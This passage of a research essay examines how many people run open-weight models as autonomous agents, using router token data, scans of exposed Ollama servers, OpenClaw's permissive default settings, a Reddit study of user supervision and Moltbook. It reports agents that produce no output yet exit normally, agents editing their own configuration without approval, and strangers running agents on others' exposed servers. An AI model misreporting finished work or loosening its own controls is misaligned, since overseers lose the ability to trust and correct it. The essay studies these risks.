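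Token counts are also a poor measure of the number of users. OpenClaw's 10.5 trillion tokens a month could come from hundreds of thousands of occasional users, or from about 5,000 agents each making an 8,000-token call every ten seconds around the clock. Today's models accept up to a million tokens at once, so far fewer agents could produce the same total. Most of these tokens are probably input. In late 2025 the average request on OpenRouter contained over 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, and a conversation's tokens are counted again each time a model processes them.

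Closed models look much more important when usage is measured in money instead of tokens. In a month when Hermes Agent used 1.96 trillion tokens, apparently in spring 2026, CodeSOTA estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 handled 106 billion of them, or about 5%. It ranked fourth by tokens but first by cost, at $1.12 million of the $3.15 million total. The $1.12 million is probably too high. At Anthropic's listed prices, it would mean that more than a quarter of Claude's tokens were output, compared with about 6% in the average OpenRouter request. At 6%, Claude would have cost about $660,000, which is still high for about 5% of the tokens.

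By November, Claude Opus 5.5 had only 2.3% of Hermes Agent's tokens, but its 1.32 trillion tokens were twelve times what Opus 4.6 had processed in that earlier month. As a group, Hermes Agent's users had kept using Claude while adding an enormous amount of traffic on cheaper models.

### How far users have moved to open models

The shift extends beyond these two agents. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that Chinese open models grew from about 2% of OpenRouter usage in mid-2025 to more than half in 2026. The 2% figure looks too low, because Aubakirova and colleagues found an average of 13% over the year to November 2025, but both sources show the share rising. Asplund also attributes the rise to cheaper tokens. He adds that developers mostly switch to open models for easier tasks, so these models' share of difficult work may be smaller than their share of tokens.

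It is safe to conclude that people now run open-weight models inside autonomous agents on a very large scale, which was not clear from the 2025 data. Open models handle most of the traffic that OpenClaw and Hermes Agent users send through OpenRouter. But token counts from one router can't show whether most people who use these agents have chosen an open model.

All of this traffic is hosted inference, so someone other than the user has some record of each request. The popular models are also far too large to run on most home computers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, and at one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 552 gigabytes of memory.

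Users of a hosted model also depend on a company to keep running it. OpenRouter's page for Step 3.5 Flash, *StepFun*, shows that no provider has served the model there since 15 November 2026, eight months after it led OpenClaw's ranking. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can still run it, but OpenRouter would have no record of that use. This missing data affects small models most. Aubakirova and colleagues found that small models' share of OpenRouter's open-weight traffic was falling, but warned that people most often run these models themselves, so their total use may have grown.

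## How many people host the models themselves, and do they run them as agents?

On an average day between February 2025 and February 2026, about 13,000 computers running Ollama, a popular free program for hosting open-weight models, accepted requests from anyone on the internet. Scans of these servers are the best measurement of self-hosted use, which OpenRouter's data doesn't cover, but they leave out private servers and don't count agents. The widely quoted finding that 48% of the servers have tool-calling capabilities is based on the models their owners had downloaded, and many of those owners may only chat with them.

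### Why home machines run small models

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into fast memory, which usually means the memory on a graphics card. The size of the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits per parameter. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, but most home users run a quantised copy, which stores them at lower precision, typically 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the file also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. Quantising makes the model somewhat less accurate but shrinks the file to less than a third of its 16-bit size.

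At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 GB. Real files are larger because they also contain scaling factors and keep some weights at higher precision. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) lists a 4-bit file of 22.6 GB for a model with 35.5 billion parameters, or 5.1 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 17 GB and fits on a 24 GB graphics card, while a model with a trillion parameters needs about 640 GB.

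| | 27 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 54 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Exactly 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 500 GB |
| Typical "4-bit" file | About 17 GB | About 640 GB |
| 24 GB cards needed for the typical file | 1 | 27 |

The conversation needs memory too, because the program keeps intermediate results for every token in it. *Optimizing Local LLM Context for Agentic Coding with Ollama and OpenCode* (tkamucheka, 2026), a personal blog post, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that takes up about 9 GB on disk but about 16 GB in use, with room for 40,960 tokens. An agent needs more room than a chat does because its scaffold sends the model the whole history at every step.

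Ollama's *Context length* recommends a context window of at least 64,000 tokens for agents, but the program defaults to 4,000 on machines with less than 24 GB of graphics memory. The average request on OpenRouter in late 2025 contained over 6,000 tokens, so an agent on such a machine would lose part of its instructions or history unless the owner changed the setting.

NVIDIA publishes a list of models for running OpenClaw at home. It recommends a 4-billion-parameter model for graphics cards with 6–8 GB of memory, a 9- or 12-billion-parameter model for 12–16 GB, and Qwen3.6 27B for 24 GB or more. For Qwen3.6 27B, it suggests a context of 65,536 tokens. On a 24 GB card, the model leaves only about 7 GB for the conversation, so owners may have to follow NVIDIA's advice to close every other program that uses the card.

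Mixture-of-experts models need much less computation than their size suggests, because they divide most of their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each token. The 35.5-billion-parameter model that Wang and Huang used has 256 such groups and sends each token through eight, so about 3 billion parameters are active at a time. All the weights still have to be in memory, because any group may be used for the next token. The main benefit is that the model can run at a usable speed on slower memory. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) recommends a model of this kind, also with about 35 billion parameters, for an ordinary computer with 32 GB of RAM.

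Even after quantisation, the largest open models are too big for most home computers. A typical 4-bit file of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would take up about 350 GB. Some well-equipped researchers also rent access to models of this class. *ClawArena* (2026), which tests how agents work with changing information, ran two open models on a machine with four 48 GB cards but used hosting companies for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5.

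### How many servers the scans found

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. To reach it from another device, the owner changes one setting, and many tutorials recommend doing so. The official Docker image, a packaged version common on rented servers, accepts outside connections by default. Since Ollama doesn't require a password, anyone who finds such a server can send it prompts unless a firewall blocks them.

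The security research group SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, looked for these servers for 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Most hosts appeared only briefly. About 23,000 hosts (13%) were observed more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations, while the 36% observed exactly once accounted for less than 1%. About 5,000 hosts were both capable and dependable, with an average uptime of 87%.

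The models on these hosts are what one would expect from the memory calculations. Of the quantisations in the scan, 72% were 4-bit formats and 19% were 16-bit. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, and the next two most common size bands were smaller. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common families by every count SentinelLABS made. A host typically stored two or three models, and the average rose from three in March to four by the end of the year. At least 201 hosts ran standard prompts for uncensored output.

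Censys had published a far lower count in *Ollama Drama* (September 2025). It found 21,100 hosts in a single day, then cut the number to about 10,600. More than half of the original hosts were on one Amazon network, and over 70% of the hosts there offered 49 or more services, which is unusual. No host at Hetzner, the next largest network, offered more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were honeypots, decoys that record what attackers do, and excluded every host with more than 45 services.

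The gap between 10,600 and 175,108 comes mostly from counting over different periods. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year and recorded totals for both shorter and longer periods.

| Scan | Period | Total over the period | On one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | 175,108 | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 | 10,473 at the start, 16,821 at the peak |
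| Censys | One day in September 2025 | – | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely honeypots |

Xu and colleagues count internet addresses. Half of the addresses responded on five days or fewer, and over a quarter on only one. Some of these were short experiments, but a home connection's address may also change, so one server can be counted repeatedly. The yearly totals therefore exaggerate the number of machines, perhaps several times over. Xu and colleagues also checked only Ollama's standard port, while Censys found more than a quarter of its servers on other ports. Allowing for that, a fair estimate is between 10,000 and 20,000 public Ollama servers at any one time. Xu and colleagues found 53% more servers at the end of their year than at the start.

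SentinelLABS doesn't mention removing honeypots. It averaged about 24,700 observations a day, which is closer to Censys's count before it removed honeypots than to its count after. If SentinelLABS recorded each host about once a day, a good part of its data may come from honeypots, which offer whatever models their designers thought would attract attackers. This makes the percentages for model sizes and capabilities less certain, although the preference for small 4-bit models fits the hardware too well to be a coincidence.

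Many of the public servers do very little. Censys sent two simple questions to every model on the 10,600 servers it studied, and only about 1,500 servers answered either one, though some of the others may have been too slow. Of the models that were running, 87% took up 10 GB or less and about 1% took up more than 50 GB. Only 0.07% took up more than 500 GB, the size of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, so a few people or organisations do host models that large and leave them open to strangers.

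### What the tool-calling flag means

SentinelLABS reports that over 48% of hosts "advertise tool-calling capabilities", and describes these hosts as set up to connect to external software, APIs or file systems. Ollama's documentation doesn't support counting these roughly 84,000 hosts as agents.

The flag comes from a request that any program can send to an Ollama server for details of a model. Ollama's *Show model details* documents the reply, which includes the model's licence, size and quantisation, and a "capabilities" field defined as a "list of supported features". The documentation's example, for a Gemma 4 model, lists text completion, thinking and vision. The reply has no field for tools that someone has connected. pkg.go.dev's *server* (2026), a reference page for Ollama's code, likewise defines the capabilities as those "that the model supports".

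Connected tools couldn't appear there anyway, because an Ollama server holds no tools and does only the model's part of the agent loop. In the weather example in Ollama's *Tool calling*, the user's program sends the server a question and a description of a temperature tool, gets a tool call back, and runs the lookup itself. The tools therefore run wherever that program runs, which may be a different computer from the server.

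The 48% is the share of hosts with at least one model that can produce tool calls in Ollama's format. A host with Qwen3, the model in Ollama's own examples, counts toward that share even if its owner only uses the model to practise French. The share is surprisingly low given that the average host has three or four models.

The number of agents could also be higher than this figure, because a scaffold can ask for commands in plain text and extract them from the reply, as AutoGPT did in 2023. This works with models that lack the flag. Most current scaffolds use proper tool calls, so a server with the flag is more likely to be used for an agent than one without it, but the scan can't show how much more likely.

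This also changes the danger that SentinelLABS describes. It warns that a "tool-enabled endpoint can execute privileged operations" for an attacker. If a stranger prompts a bare Ollama server and gets a tool call back, the call arrives at the stranger's own computer and nothing happens on the server. The warning is right about a complete application, with its tools and documents, that someone has also left open to the internet. (Xu and colleagues mention flaws in Ollama that have allowed attackers to run code on a server, but those are ordinary software bugs and have nothing to do with the flag.)

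Strangers can run their own agents on someone else's hardware. They supply the scaffold, the tools and the goal, while the owner supplies the model and pays for the electricity, possibly without knowing. SentinelLABS mentions spam and phishing as likely uses for this free computing power. Only the person who started such an agent would be in a position to supervise it.

### Who is missing from the scans

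Scans can't detect the safest and most convenient setup for a local agent, so the counts above leave out everyone who uses it. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this setup, with both programs installed on one machine and each answering only requests from that machine. NVIDIA's guide for home users connects OpenClaw to the model in the same way, and warns them never to expose OpenClaw's dashboard to the internet without a login. The scans also cover only Ollama, so they miss people who run models with llama.cpp, LM Studio or vLLM, which the guides also recommend.

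The scans overrepresent people who opened a server by accident or copied a setting from a tutorial without understanding it, as well as rented machines in data centres. It is hard to say by how much. Xu and colleagues could classify 43% of addresses by name, and cloud and hosting companies owned 57% of those. SentinelLABS classified its hosts by network and put 56% on telecom networks, which include home connections. A second classification in the same report puts 32% on telecom networks and 32% with the largest cloud companies. Both methods leave a sizeable share of hosts unassigned.

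Both biases make the scans a poor guide to agent use. The total number of self-hosted servers must be well above 20,000, since Ollama is closed to outside connections by default, but we can't calculate how many are hidden from the number that are visible. The share running agents probably also differs between hidden and visible servers, because people who want to chat from a phone have to open the server, which is unnecessary for an agent on the same computer as the model.

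Even a count of every Ollama installation would be misleading as a measure of self-hosting, because Ollama also offers cloud models that run on the company's servers. Users start these with much the same command as a local model, so they may be using hosted inference without thinking of it that way.

Scans don't show what owners use their servers for. Researchers could find out by surveying people who run local models, asking whether they connect the models to an agent, what the agent may do without approval, and whether they stay to watch it. The survey would have to reach people outside online enthusiast forums, because agent use is probably far more common among forum members than among people who installed Ollama once to try it.

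### People who do run local agents

Individual cases of people running self-hosted open-weight models as agents are easy to find. One user, tkamucheka, runs the 14-billion-parameter model mentioned above in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on two graphics cards with 20 GB of memory in total. tkamucheka doesn't say in the post how closely anyone supervises the agent. Setting it up took a short configuration file and two commands. Ollama can also connect an open model to Claude Code with a single command.

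Companies evidently expect others to do the same. On 27 March 2026, after Anthropic had limited the use of Claude subscriptions in open agent platforms, Hugging Face published instructions for moving an OpenClaw agent to an open model. The instructions cover a hosted route, for people who want "the best models" or lack the hardware, and a local route, for those who want privacy, full control and no charge for each request. Hugging Face sells hosted models and NVIDIA sells graphics cards, so their guides are better evidence that local agents are easy to set up than that many people run them.

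Saving money is a weaker reason to self-host than it used to be. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, a job that uses 2.4 million tokens costs around 40 cents, while a suitable graphics card costs far more. People who buy hardware specifically to self-host therefore probably do so mainly for privacy and control. Those who already own a gaming computer can try a local agent for free.

### How well small models work as agents

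A local agent is relevant to the claim about capable models only if its model can finish a task. Wang and Huang tested this for small models, using four with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters that fit on an 8 GB graphics card. They ran each model in five scaffolds on 18 tasks that required it to produce files, which a program then checked.

In 127 of 357 usable runs (36%), the agent produced none of the files it was supposed to. In 85 of those 127, the program still ended normally, with no sign of a problem, so someone who left the agent running overnight and checked only its exit status would think the work was done.

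The choice of scaffold made a large difference. The share of runs that produced no files ranged from 6% with Mingbird, which is built for small models, to 69% with mini-swe-agent, which requires the model to use a command line unaided. Mingbird has a rule that blocks repeated actions, and these few lines of ordinary software largely prevent the endless loops once seen in AutoGPT. With the smallest model, removing that one rule lowered the average score by 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and left eight of the 18 tasks without a file.

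Mingbird is Wang and Huang's own program, and they also designed the tasks, so its lead deserves some suspicion. The results for other scaffolds are more convincing. At the largest model size, goose, an independent product, got perfect scores on eight of the 18 tasks, as many as Mingbird. With the 4.7-billion-parameter model, pi, a scaffold with only four tools, always left a file. So a model that fits on a cheap graphics card can complete short, well-defined jobs if its owner picks a suitable scaffold.

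Models at the upper end of what a home machine can run do better, but they are just as sensitive to the scaffold, the software that runs them as agents. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on one software task. The configuration that used the fewest tokens took 17,416 and passed all four checks, while another scaffold needed 2.4 million, about 138 times as many. The paper calls the first configuration viable on a single workstation and the second not. This was only one task, but a home user who finds that local agents don't work may be using the wrong scaffold.

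Training can also make up for some of the difference in size. *ClawGym* (2026) trained compact open-weight models on artificial examples of the kind of work people give OpenClaw. One of them, which has about 30 billion parameters going by its name, scored higher than a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, had the highest average on the benchmark. The same people built the benchmark and generated the training data, so the results probably overstate how capable the trained models are. But anyone can repeat this kind of training on downloadable weights, and the resulting model still fits on a home machine.

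Many people already own hardware that can run models capable of short tasks, and they can leave one working overnight without any company receiving a record of it. Long and difficult work requires the largest open models, and private users who run those unattended will nearly always do so on a hosting company's servers.

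## How much access and supervision do users give their agents?

By default, OpenClaw runs shell commands on the user's computer without asking, so people who install it can end up with an unsupervised agent without deciding to. Apparently no one has published a figure for how many of them tighten the settings. The best evidence of how they behave is a study of 73,093 Reddit posts, and the best measurements come from Anthropic's closed coding agent. In both, users tend to resist approving every step, but many keep some other form of control.

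### What OpenClaw allows by default

A shell command is a text instruction to the operating system. An agent that can run any command can do almost anything the user's account can do, such as installing software or uploading private files. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* warns that commands can create, edit or delete files wherever the machine permits. Turning off the agent's separate file-editing tools doesn't prevent this.

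OpenClaw's "security" setting determines which commands the agent may run: none, only those on a list, or all of them. Its "ask" setting determines when a person has to approve a command: never, when it isn't on the list, or always. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, as of November 2026, the defaults on the user's own machine are "full" and "off", so the agent can run any command without approval. The documentation calls this combination YOLO ("you only live once") mode.

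Users can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a bad command can do. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes this as optional. Without it, the agent's tools run directly on the user's machine. The default for shell commands in a sandbox is "deny", so the documented defaults are stricter for a sandboxed agent than for one running directly on the machine.

The agent's access to accounts depends on what the user connects. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage among the possible channels. OpenClaw also has a browser tool that can act on websites where the user is logged in. OpenClaw saves transcripts and other data between sessions, so a private detail or a planted instruction from one conversation can affect a later one.

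According to OpenClaw's documentation, an agent running with full access, which includes the default permissions, can make permitted changes to its own persistent configuration without asking for approval. An agent running with restricted access needs a person's approval for the same changes. Software updates always need an explicit request from the user.

These defaults fit OpenClaw's security guidance, in which the developers assume a personal assistant with one trusted operator and warn that the program can't safely separate users who don't trust each other. Someone who owns both the computer and the agent may see little need to approve the agent's actions. The developers' assumption is weaker when the agent reads email or web pages, since other people write those.

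Anyone who wants more supervision can choose among five modes. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* defines them as follows.

| Mode | What happens when the agent requests a shell command |
|---|---|
| Deny | OpenClaw blocks it |
| Allowlist | OpenClaw runs it if it is on the list and otherwise refuses without asking |
| Ask | OpenClaw runs it if it is on the list and otherwise asks a person |
| Auto | OpenClaw runs it if it is on the list and otherwise sends it to an automatic reviewer |
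| Full | OpenClaw runs it without the ordinary prompts |

OpenClaw's documentation recommends "auto" for coding agents. In this mode, an automatic reviewer can allow a command of low or medium risk once, refuse it and give the agent a reason, or pass it to a person. After three refusals in a row on the main machine, a person has to decide. Anthropic has made a similar substitute for human approval the default in Claude Code, a closed scaffold, while users of the open-source OpenClaw have to turn it on.

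### How OpenClaw's defaults changed in 2026

OpenClaw's documentation used to describe stricter defaults. In an older version, OpenClaw sent shell commands to the sandbox by default. According to another undated copy, approvals on the user's machine still apply unless the user sets security to "full" and ask to "off". By 17 April 2026, a copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* stated that running without approval "is now the default host behavior". The documentation shipped with version 2026.5.7 also gives this as the default.

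The change seems recent, given the word "now", but the copies include no exact date or reason. It was possibly made because people talk to OpenClaw through a chat app or leave it running on a machine with no screen, where they may never see a prompt. The older default also gave less protection than it might appear, because commands already ran on the host unless the user had turned sandboxing on.

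Later releases added controls but kept the permissive default. In April, OpenClaw's default was to run a command that needed approval if nobody could be reached to give it. By July, it refused such commands by default. The change matters only to users who have turned on approval prompts, since the standard settings usually don't ask for approval.

OpenClaw's August release notes, *v2026.8.1*, describe a choice of read-only, guarded, workspace or full access for each session. In a read-only session, OpenClaw withholds its own editing tools and blocks the agent's shell commands, according to its *Policy as code*. Existing sessions without a chosen mode kept their previous settings after the upgrade, so people who had been running an agent without prompts since spring could notice no difference.

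The August release also made approvals more convenient. Users can respond to approval requests from a phone or an Apple Watch, and they can approve a scheduled job once and let it repeat under a "standing grant". OpenClaw shows the exact command each grant covers and how often the job has used it. If the user revokes the grant, the job needs approval again the next time it runs. An agent that tidies a folder every night can therefore run unattended with permission for only that command.

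An "always allow" answer now also covers less, applying only to the same command with the same arguments in the same directory. Entries saved before the August release didn't specify a directory, and OpenClaw deactivated them. Users who had approval prompts turned on had to approve those commands again.

### Hermes Agent's controls

Hermes Agent has a similar range of access. Nous Research's documentation index lists connections to more than 20 messaging platforms and options to run the agent's commands on the user's own machine, in a Docker container (a common kind of sandbox), or on another computer. The agent's approval system is for dangerous commands, so routine ones presumably run without a prompt. How often users see a prompt will then depend on which commands count as dangerous and where they run them.

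Hermes Agent can also take snapshots of files, which users can restore after a destructive operation such as deleting a folder. This suits the overnight jobs and standing goals that the program supports, because snapshots work without supervision. However, restoring a snapshot can't undo actions such as sending an email.

### What OpenClaw users describe on Reddit

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked on Reddit for evidence of how people use these settings, which documentation can't show. They collected 1.1 million posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. An automated screen kept 187,479 in which people described their own use of the agent or attempts to use it.

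GPT-5 mini, a closed model from OpenAI, then labelled each post with the main human value at stake, the part of the agent involved, whether the user's experience met the value, and any outcome the user described. A complaint about an unexpected bill might get the labels "affordability", "resource accounting", "not met" and "resource burden". The researchers used 21 values in six groups, taking twelve from an established list in design research and developing the other nine for this study. After they removed posts without a complete set of valid labels, 73,093 remained.

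The researchers checked the labels, though not very strictly. In a trial on 50 posts, 90% of those that passed the screen were real first-person accounts, and 78% of all such accounts passed. Six people then reviewed the model's labels on 400 other posts. The labels were at least 90% accurate for every type, but they scored between 0.60 and 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common categories equally, so the figures for rare categories are less reliable. The reviewers could see the model's answers before giving their own, which probably raised agreement, and the researchers had used the same 400 posts to refine their definitions.

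Autonomy was the most common user value, at 19.9% of posts, followed by dependability at 19.8% and affordability at 14.0%. Autonomy belongs to a group that covers the user's goals and state of mind while the agent works, so the 19.9% doesn't measure how many agents ran by themselves.

| Group of values | What the posts concern | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Operation | The user's goals and state of mind while the agent acts | 77.3% |
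| Reviewability | Seeing, approving and answering for the agent's actions | 53.9% |
| Affordable Operation | Money and other resources | 47.9% |
| Dependable Operation | Whether the agent keeps working and can be repaired | 46.9% |
| Bounded Reach | What the agent may access and who controls it | 44.4% |
| Equitable Access | Who is able to use the agent | 42.8% |

People who wrote about pursuing their own goals (autonomy) were mostly satisfied, while most of those who wrote about limits on the agent's access (bounded reach) described the limits as missing, weak or under threat. After Ma and colleagues adjusted for which part of the agent each post discussed, the share of positive posts was still 17 percentage points higher than expected for autonomy and nearly 11 points lower for bounded reach.

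Relatively few users wrote mainly about supervision. Approval prompts and other human intervention were the main subject of about 2,000 posts, or less than 3%, as estimated from the published percentages. Costs and billing were the main subject of 9,483 posts, or 13%. Each post was labeled with only one main subject, so someone who complained about a bill may also have approved every command. But the difference suggests that users found money a more pressing problem than oversight.

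Ma and colleagues also report that users kept giving their agents access to more things. One user was setting up a phone number and "access to a debit card with access to capital". A researcher drew this theme from a sample of posts, and the paper gives no count of users who widened or withdrew access.

The choice of posts also favoured this theme. The researcher read 240 excerpts, 20 for each of the two most common outcomes in every group of values. Access widened in the excerpts on autonomy, and about 93% of the posts they came from were success stories. A user who took away the agent's email password after a scare would more likely appear under Bounded Reach. Users who are happy with an agent do seem to give it more to do, but the study can't show that this is more common than restricting it.

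The percentages are also shares of posts rather than users, and one enthusiastic or angry person may have written dozens. People who post about OpenClaw on Reddit probably also tinker with it more than most users do. Data collection ended nine days after the earliest dated copy of the new, permissive default, so many of the posts may describe a version that still asked for approval.

The study doesn't separate open models from closed ones either, so it can't show whether people who choose an open model also supervise it less. The quoted posts include both kinds. One user was about to replace a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with Gemma, both from open-weight families, and another was paying for Claude Sonnet. The model core, meaning the language model and its configuration, was the most discussed part of the agent, at 26.4% of posts, but the paper doesn't give results by model.

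### Auto-approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy measured behaviour directly, but only with closed models. New users of Claude Code ran about 20% of sessions with full auto-approval, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between two user messages) compared with 5% for new users.

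The two trends are compatible. Someone who approves each command has little reason to interrupt, because they can say no at the next prompt. With auto-approval on, interrupting is the only way to stop a mistake before it is finished. The experienced users seem to have moved from approving actions to monitoring them. Their interruptions show that some of them were watching, but in the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt, they may have been following closely or not watching at all.

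Part of the difference may also come from who keeps using the tool. People who reach 750 sessions are early and heavy users, and they may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. But practice probably has some effect too. In Anthropic's later experiment, testers refused less often as they answered more prompts within a single session.

The rate of auto-approval is probably higher for OpenClaw. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so the 20–40% had chosen to turn the prompts off. OpenClaw users now have to turn prompts on, and most people leave most settings alone. But auto-approval is riskier for someone whose agent handles their mail than for a programmer, who can usually undo a bad edit, so some OpenClaw users will have added restrictions. I still expect well over half of OpenClaw sessions to run without routine approval prompts, but nobody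 has published the logs that would confirm it.

Comparable figures don't seem to exist for open-source coding agents such as goose and OpenCode. According to OpenClaw's documentation, goose enforces approvals in its code, as Claude Code does, so it could in principle record which approvals users grant or turn off. But that record would be on the user's machine, so the developer would see it only if the user agreed to send it.

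Users can also keep some limits on an agent when they turn on auto-approval. In Claude Code, rules that forbid a tool still apply when the user has switched off permission prompts, according to Anthropic's documentation. A session on full auto-approval might have access to the whole computer or only to a single project folder. Counting such sessions therefore shows how often agents run without prompts, but only roughly how much they can do unsupervised.

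### How much of Moltbook was autonomous?

In late January 2026, Moltbook opened as a social network on which AI agents would post and people could only read. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw. Their posts are poor evidence of how agents behave unsupervised, because nobody could tell from a post whether the agent had come up with it or its owner had asked for it. Even so, posts about consciousness, religion and hostility to humans went viral, and many readers took them as a sign of what agents do when left alone.

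The security company Wiz discovered an exposed Moltbook database and found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook didn't limit how many agents a person could register and had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI model, so anyone could post as one with a short script. The 1.5 million accounts therefore can't be counted as 1.5 million autonomous agents, and 17,000 is a better upper limit on the number of people who had set one up by then.

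Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the timing of posts to look for human involvement. OpenClaw's "heartbeat" wakes an agent at regular intervals to check for tasks. If the agent posts only on its heartbeat, its posts are evenly spaced, and instructions from its owner disrupt that spacing. Li examined six of the phenomena that had made Moltbook famous and couldn't trace any of them to a clearly autonomous account.

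The timing of posts is only indirect evidence of how much an owner directed them. An owner who dictated a manifesto and one who typed "go and post something" could both produce an irregular pattern. Posts at regular intervals may also reflect human direction, since the owner may have written a dramatic character into the agent's standing instructions weeks before, much as ChaosGPT's author did. A simple script with no language model could also post on a perfect schedule.

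The viral posts are therefore weak evidence of what agents do unprompted, and much better evidence that people enjoy making an agent look independent, which was already clear in 2023. Moltbook also had many dull accounts that posted on schedule and attracted no attention. These are closer to agents running with high autonomy and little oversight than the famous accounts are, although posting on a forum for bots gives an agent very limited access. Moltbook's posts don't reliably identify the model that wrote them, so we can't tell from them how many of these accounts used open-weight models.

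### Which checks users drop, and which they keep

Users object most to prompts that interrupt work they have already asked for. One person in the Reddit study asked how to stop a Mac Mini from "continu[ing] to request permissions to do things I am asking it to do". The user apparently saw the repeated requests as a faulty setup rather than as protection. Another user ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step by hand. Full auto-approval would have solved the problem immediately for both of them.

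Checks that don't interrupt the work are more popular. Ma and colleagues describe a user who had delegated pitching guest posts to an agent. The user had given it instructions in advance, so it objected to a topic outside the user's expertise. Another user, whose agent sent out messages, kept one standing rule, "nothing sends without a human". This user had cut their involvement to deciding whether to send, the step that couldn't be undone.

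Other users restricted access before starting the agent. One rented a server from Amazon so that OpenClaw couldn't reach the files at home. Another used only local models for internal material, which protects the data from a hosting company but doesn't limit what the agent does on the machine. Once in place, both restrictions work without the user's attention.

People also like being able to see what the agent has done. One user who switched to a display of the agent's tool calls and reasoning called it "a huge sanity saver". Users choose when, and whether, to check such a log.

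The same preference may explain a difference in the Reddit figures. When the main subject of a post was human oversight, such as approval gates, the experience met the user's values in 67.7% of cases. When the main outcome was the work of supervising, that happened in only 29.4% of 1,914 posts, and supervision had a negative balance in all six groups of values. People seem to like being able to stop an agent but dislike having to do it often. This would also explain why Claude Code's users reject plans, which they see before the work starts, far more often than permission prompts.

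Cost has also held users back. An agent that wakes up regularly uses tokens even when it has nothing to do, and one user had been paying Claude Sonnet's prices for 48 silent checks a day. Another complained that OpenClaw was sending more than 100,000 input tokens with a message as short as "test", despite the user's alerts and automatic trimming to prevent this. Among posts about different parts of the agent, those about resource accounting had the lowest satisfaction rate, at 35.3%.

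Cheap open models make cost less of a limit on how long agents run. If an agent makes those 48 checks a day and sends 100,000 tokens each time, it uses 4.8 million input tokens a day. That would cost 72 cents on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices, even with no discount for cached text. Few people would turn off a useful agent to save 72 cents a day. In the Reddit study, many users who were unhappy with the cost switched to another plan or a cheaper agent instead of stopping, so lower prices will probably lead to more hours of unattended running.

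Unreliability is harder to get around. Some users reported that their agents produced a plan but never carried it out, however often the user approved it. Others found that free models could fail without an error message and leave a stub in place of the finished work. These users went back to checking the results themselves, oversight they hadn't chosen and would presumably drop if the agent improved. Wang and Huang found the same fault in their test runs of small local models, so people who self-host have more reason than most to check.

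These users seldom gave up on agents after failures. They tried another model, moved to a different host or gave the agent easier work. One user who had helped others debug their OpenClaw setups observed that the setups that lasted were those whose owners could explain in one sentence what the agent did. A task that narrow is easy to leave running with little supervision, and this is probably how unattended use begins for many people. If the agent does the job for a month without trouble, the user then gives it another job, and perhaps the password to another account.

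## What happens when agents are given crypto wallets?

An agent with a crypto wallet can pay for things without a bank account, and nobody can reverse a payment once it has gone through. Since 2024 several projects have given agents such wallets, and some let the agent make payments without a person's approval. The most famous agent, Truth Terminal, ran on an open-weight model, but its developer held the wallet and picked its posts. The makers of agents that could spend money by themselves mostly don't name the models in their descriptions.

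### How an agent can hold money

A bank has to verify a customer's identity before it opens an account, and a language model has no identity documents. A crypto network such as Ethereum or Solana doesn't require any. Money on the network belongs to an address, and whoever has the address's private key, a secret number that any computer can generate in an instant, can spend it. To make a payment, the holder uses the key to sign a message that gives the amount and the recipient. The computers that run the network check that the signature matches the address and that the balance is large enough, then add the payment to a public ledger. They can't determine whether a person or a program signed the message.

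The model outputs a tool call with an amount and an address, and wallet software in the scaffold signs the payment and submits it. The model never needs to see the key. The agent's freedom with the money therefore depends on who else can use the key and whether anyone must approve a payment before the software signs it.

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent proposes payments and a person makes them. An artist writing on CUNY Academic Commons describes an automated art purchase in which agents handled everything except the payment, which the artist sent by hand from a Coinbase account. The artist saw this as the one unfinished part and planned to give the agent its own wallet next.

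An agent can also sign its own transactions within limits. *Agentic wallet contracts*, part of the TON blockchain's documentation, describes a wallet with two keys. The agent signs with an operator key, which works only for that wallet, and the owner has a separate key that can withdraw the money or cancel the operator key at any time. The agent can lose everything in its own wallet, but it can't access the owner's main one.

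Finally, the key can be stored where no person can read it. Phala's *Truth of AI Agent* points out that whoever runs an ordinary server can read the keys stored on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that keeps a program and its data inaccessible even to the machine's owner. If a program generates a key inside a TEE and never outputs it, only that program can sign with it.

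### Truth Terminal

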